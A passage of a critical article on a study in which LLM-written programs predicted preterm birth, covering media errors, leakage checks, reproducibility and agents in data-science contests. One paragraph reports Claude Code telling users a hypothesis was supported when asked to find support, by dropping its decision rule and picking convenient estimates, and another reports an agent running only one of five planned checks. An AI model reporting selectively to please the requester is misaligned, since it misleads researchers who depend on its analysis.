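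Headlines saying that AI beat or outperformed human teams are true of one of the four tasks, dating the placenta. The two tasks that involved predicting preterm birth had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.59. Live Science, the release and the other articles discussed here all omit these figures, so readers could not tell that the predictions were poor.

UCSF had been more forthcoming about the human teams. Its earlier article on the bacterial competition said the top models had "up to 87% accuracy" for early preterm birth and up to 69% for preterm birth. Those figures are AUROCs, not accuracies. If the 2026 release had reported the LLM-written programs in the same way, it would have given 59% and 57%, which would have fit poorly with a headline about accurate prediction.

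Some articles added errors of their own:

- AcademicJobs' *Generative AI Outperforms Human Teams in Analyzing Complex Medical Datasets* says that four AI tools matched the top human performers.
- *AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) says that AI did worst on the placental task, which was the only one where it beat the top team.
- European Animal Research Association's *AI chatbots aid pregnancy big data analysis* (2026) attributes Adi Tarca's remark about access to Victor Tarca, the high school student. The slip turns a professor's prediction into what looks like a beginner's own experience.

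The most careful account is ScienceBlog's *With Right Prompts, AI Can Analyze Big Data Accurately*. It gives the placental errors of 1.12 and 1.24 weeks, explains that the top human teams did better on the other three tasks, and mentions those teams' advantages. Its one overstatement is the suggestion that the absence of leakage reflects the quality of the LLMs' training data. The prompts described data already split into training and test sets, so there was little reason for the programs to combine them.

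### What a novice could check alone

Someone with no expert colleagues can still catch a useless model by comparing its RMSE with the standard deviation of the true ages, or its AUROC with 0.5. Results that are too good are harder to recognise as a problem.

Researchers can check for leakage by scrambling the outcomes at random, as Hornaday and colleagues did, and rerunning the whole program, including any feature selection. The test score should then drop to the level of guessing. If it stays high, information is leaking from the test set. A novice could ask an LLM to write this check, but would first have to know that it exists. The check can also miss some problems, such as the same woman appearing in both the training and test sets, because scrambling each sample separately breaks the link between her samples.

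Researchers can also check a result by repeating the analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that LLMs gave different results from the same prompt and settings. Some differences came from details as small as how a program sorted records with the same date, which changed which record counted as a patient's first. The paper recommends running the analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. It tested only one task on one data set, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

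Disagreement between runs is a warning, but agreement proves little, as the identical and nearly useless predictions on the bacterial tasks show.

#### Tests of agents without expert help

DrivenData, which runs data-science competitions, tried to find out how far a complete beginner could get with an agent. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex 24 hours on past contests. Staff told the agents to continue when they stopped but gave no data-science advice.

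One contest used tabular data, as the DREAM tasks did, to predict who had received flu vaccines. Claude came 251st out of 2,277 and closed 93% of the gap between the organisers' simple example and the winning entry. In a contest on recordings of children's speech, Claude came 33rd out of 37, and its final entry scored worse than the organisers' example. An earlier version that it had passed over would have come 19th.

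In a third contest, on wildlife photographs, Claude set up a check on five splits of the data but ran only one. A beginner would be unlikely to notice. Clark also warns that people with little expertise can reach a good result quickly and then get stuck, because they don't understand what the agent has built.

Both models are about a year old, but newer ones have not removed the need for expertise. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) compared AI systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with people in a data-science competition across six fields. The best systems beat the weaker participants, but every system working alone scored below the strongest teams of people using AI.

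#### Asking for the answer you want

A novice could also get a misleading conclusion from a sound analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs each. In 10% of runs with a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, it reached that conclusion in 90% of runs, although its numerical estimates barely changed.

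The agent reached that conclusion by leaving out its decision rule. Under such a rule, the hypothesis might count as supported only if four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Without one, an agent can pick whichever estimates suit the request.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that AI makes selective reporting easier, since a researcher can quickly run dozens of analyses and publish the most convenient one. Prediction contests are less vulnerable to this because the organisers fix the measure of success in advance, a protection that a researcher working alone lacks. Researchers could also use the same tools to run dozens of analyses and publish them all, which would show how much the answer depends on the method.

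### Will everyone submit the same model?

Sarwal and colleagues see both a benefit and dangers in LLMs writing similar code. Standard code would make analyses more consistent and easier to reproduce, which is hard to achieve when many teams work separately. But it could also lead to ties and give the organisers less insight, and the shared method may be a poor one.

Competitions would also lose much of the gain from averaging different models. Suppose $k$ models have errors that average zero, each with RMSE $\sigma$, and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their predictions has

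$$\text{RMSE}=\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging ten models that each have an RMSE of 5 weeks would give an RMSE of about 3.7 weeks if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 4.8 weeks if it is 0.9. If the models are identical, the correlation is 1 and the RMSE stays at 5 weeks. The bacterial competition's organisers could not have reached their combined AUROC of 0.74 with copies of one model.

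#### Evidence from other contests

The largest test of this worry so far is partly reassuring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 public programs from 285 Kaggle competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. One sign of AI's influence is the choice of random seed. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

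Burtch then measured how similar the code was in its literal wording and, using a model trained to match code by purpose, in its approach. After ChatGPT's release, the wording grew more alike, especially in variable names and in the code for loading and plotting data. The overall variety of approaches did not change significantly, and calls to machine-learning algorithms did not become more alike.

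Researchers benefit from loading and plotting data in a standard way, while competitions benefit from a variety of prediction models. However, contests with more code that appeared to be AI-written had slightly more similar approaches. Scores also dropped more between the public leaderboard and the final hidden test in contests with more uniform entries, though this does not show that uniformity caused the drops.

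Burtch's explanation is that people choose the algorithm themselves and leave the details to the LLM. In the preterm birth study, the prompts also left the choice of algorithm to the LLM, and several programs were identical. Convergence is therefore a greater risk when entrants give the LLM the whole task, as beginners are most likely to do.

The kind of task matters too. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers who used an LLM wrote solutions to algorithmic problems that were 44.9% closer to one another than the solutions of programmers who didn't. On open-ended design tasks, the two groups' solutions were equally varied. Fitting a standard model to a table of data is probably more like solving the algorithmic problems.

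Agents may be less uniform than single-shot LLMs because they can try several methods. In the immigration test, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 16 for a sample of human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex matched the human teams' variety overall, though it used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs.

#### What competitions are for

Many identical entries in the middle of the ranking do little harm if organisers only want the best model. Clark points out that only the top few solutions ever mattered, and expects people with deep expertise to keep producing them, now with agents' help. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes one such win in March 2026, in which three LLM agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. NVIDIA sells the chips used for such experiments, so it has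 an interest in promoting this way of working.

The organisers of DREAM challenges also want to learn which methods and features predict an outcome, so they need a variety of entries. They could count entries with identical predictions as one, or ask entrants to state which decisions an LLM made. They could also let AI systems compete separately. Ishihara's slides on Kaggle's future, *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望* (2026), quote Kaggle's Meg Risdal calling for "competitions, but for models and agents".

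### Privacy and cost

The failure of the smaller local LLMs would matter most to researchers using agents, because agents can send patient data to an outside company as they work. Clark notes that competition rules often forbid sending sensitive data to outside companies, and estimates that local models are roughly a year behind the best cloud models. The gap may now be smaller on biological data, since the open model GLM 5.2 came close to the leaders on BixBench3. But large open models need expensive hardware, so small laboratories may not benefit.

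A laboratory could also give a cloud agent an invented table with the same columns as the real one. The agent could debug its code on it, and the researchers could then run the finished program on the real data on their own computer. This would let the agent fix errors such as a wrong column name without exposing any patient's data. It would not help the agent choose a method, because invented data do not contain the real patterns.

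Sarwal and colleagues list the cost of advanced LLMs as a challenge but give no figures. The cost hardly matters for one page of code, but agents cost more. Clark found it difficult to run one for 24 hours without reaching a usage limit or spending a lot. Still, the newer agents on the BixBench3 leaderboard cost between about $1 and $88 per study, which is small compared with the cost of collecting samples from hundreds of women.

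### The bottleneck that remains

Faster coding makes good data more valuable. The vaginal bacteria collection took years to assemble, and Oskotsky told March of Dimes that it is "sizable, feature-rich, and well-documented" and called it a "rare resource".

Sirota told Live Science that generative AI can also speed up cleaning and standardising data. That is plausible for routine steps, but AI agents tested on BixBench3 did much worse when they had to start from very large sets of raw data. Sirota and Oskotsky's group has built ChatPTB, a tool that answers questions about preterm birth research. According to March of Dimes, it draws only on papers that the charity funded. This may make its answers more reliable, but it leaves out research the charity did not fund.

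LLMs cannot replace samples from pregnant women. The best LLM-written program for early preterm birth has an estimated 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.76, which is wide largely because the test set had only 13 early cases. By the same formula, halving the width would require about 50 early cases. If 16 in 1,000 women give birth before 32 weeks, researchers would have to recruit about 3,100 women and follow them through pregnancy to get that many cases.
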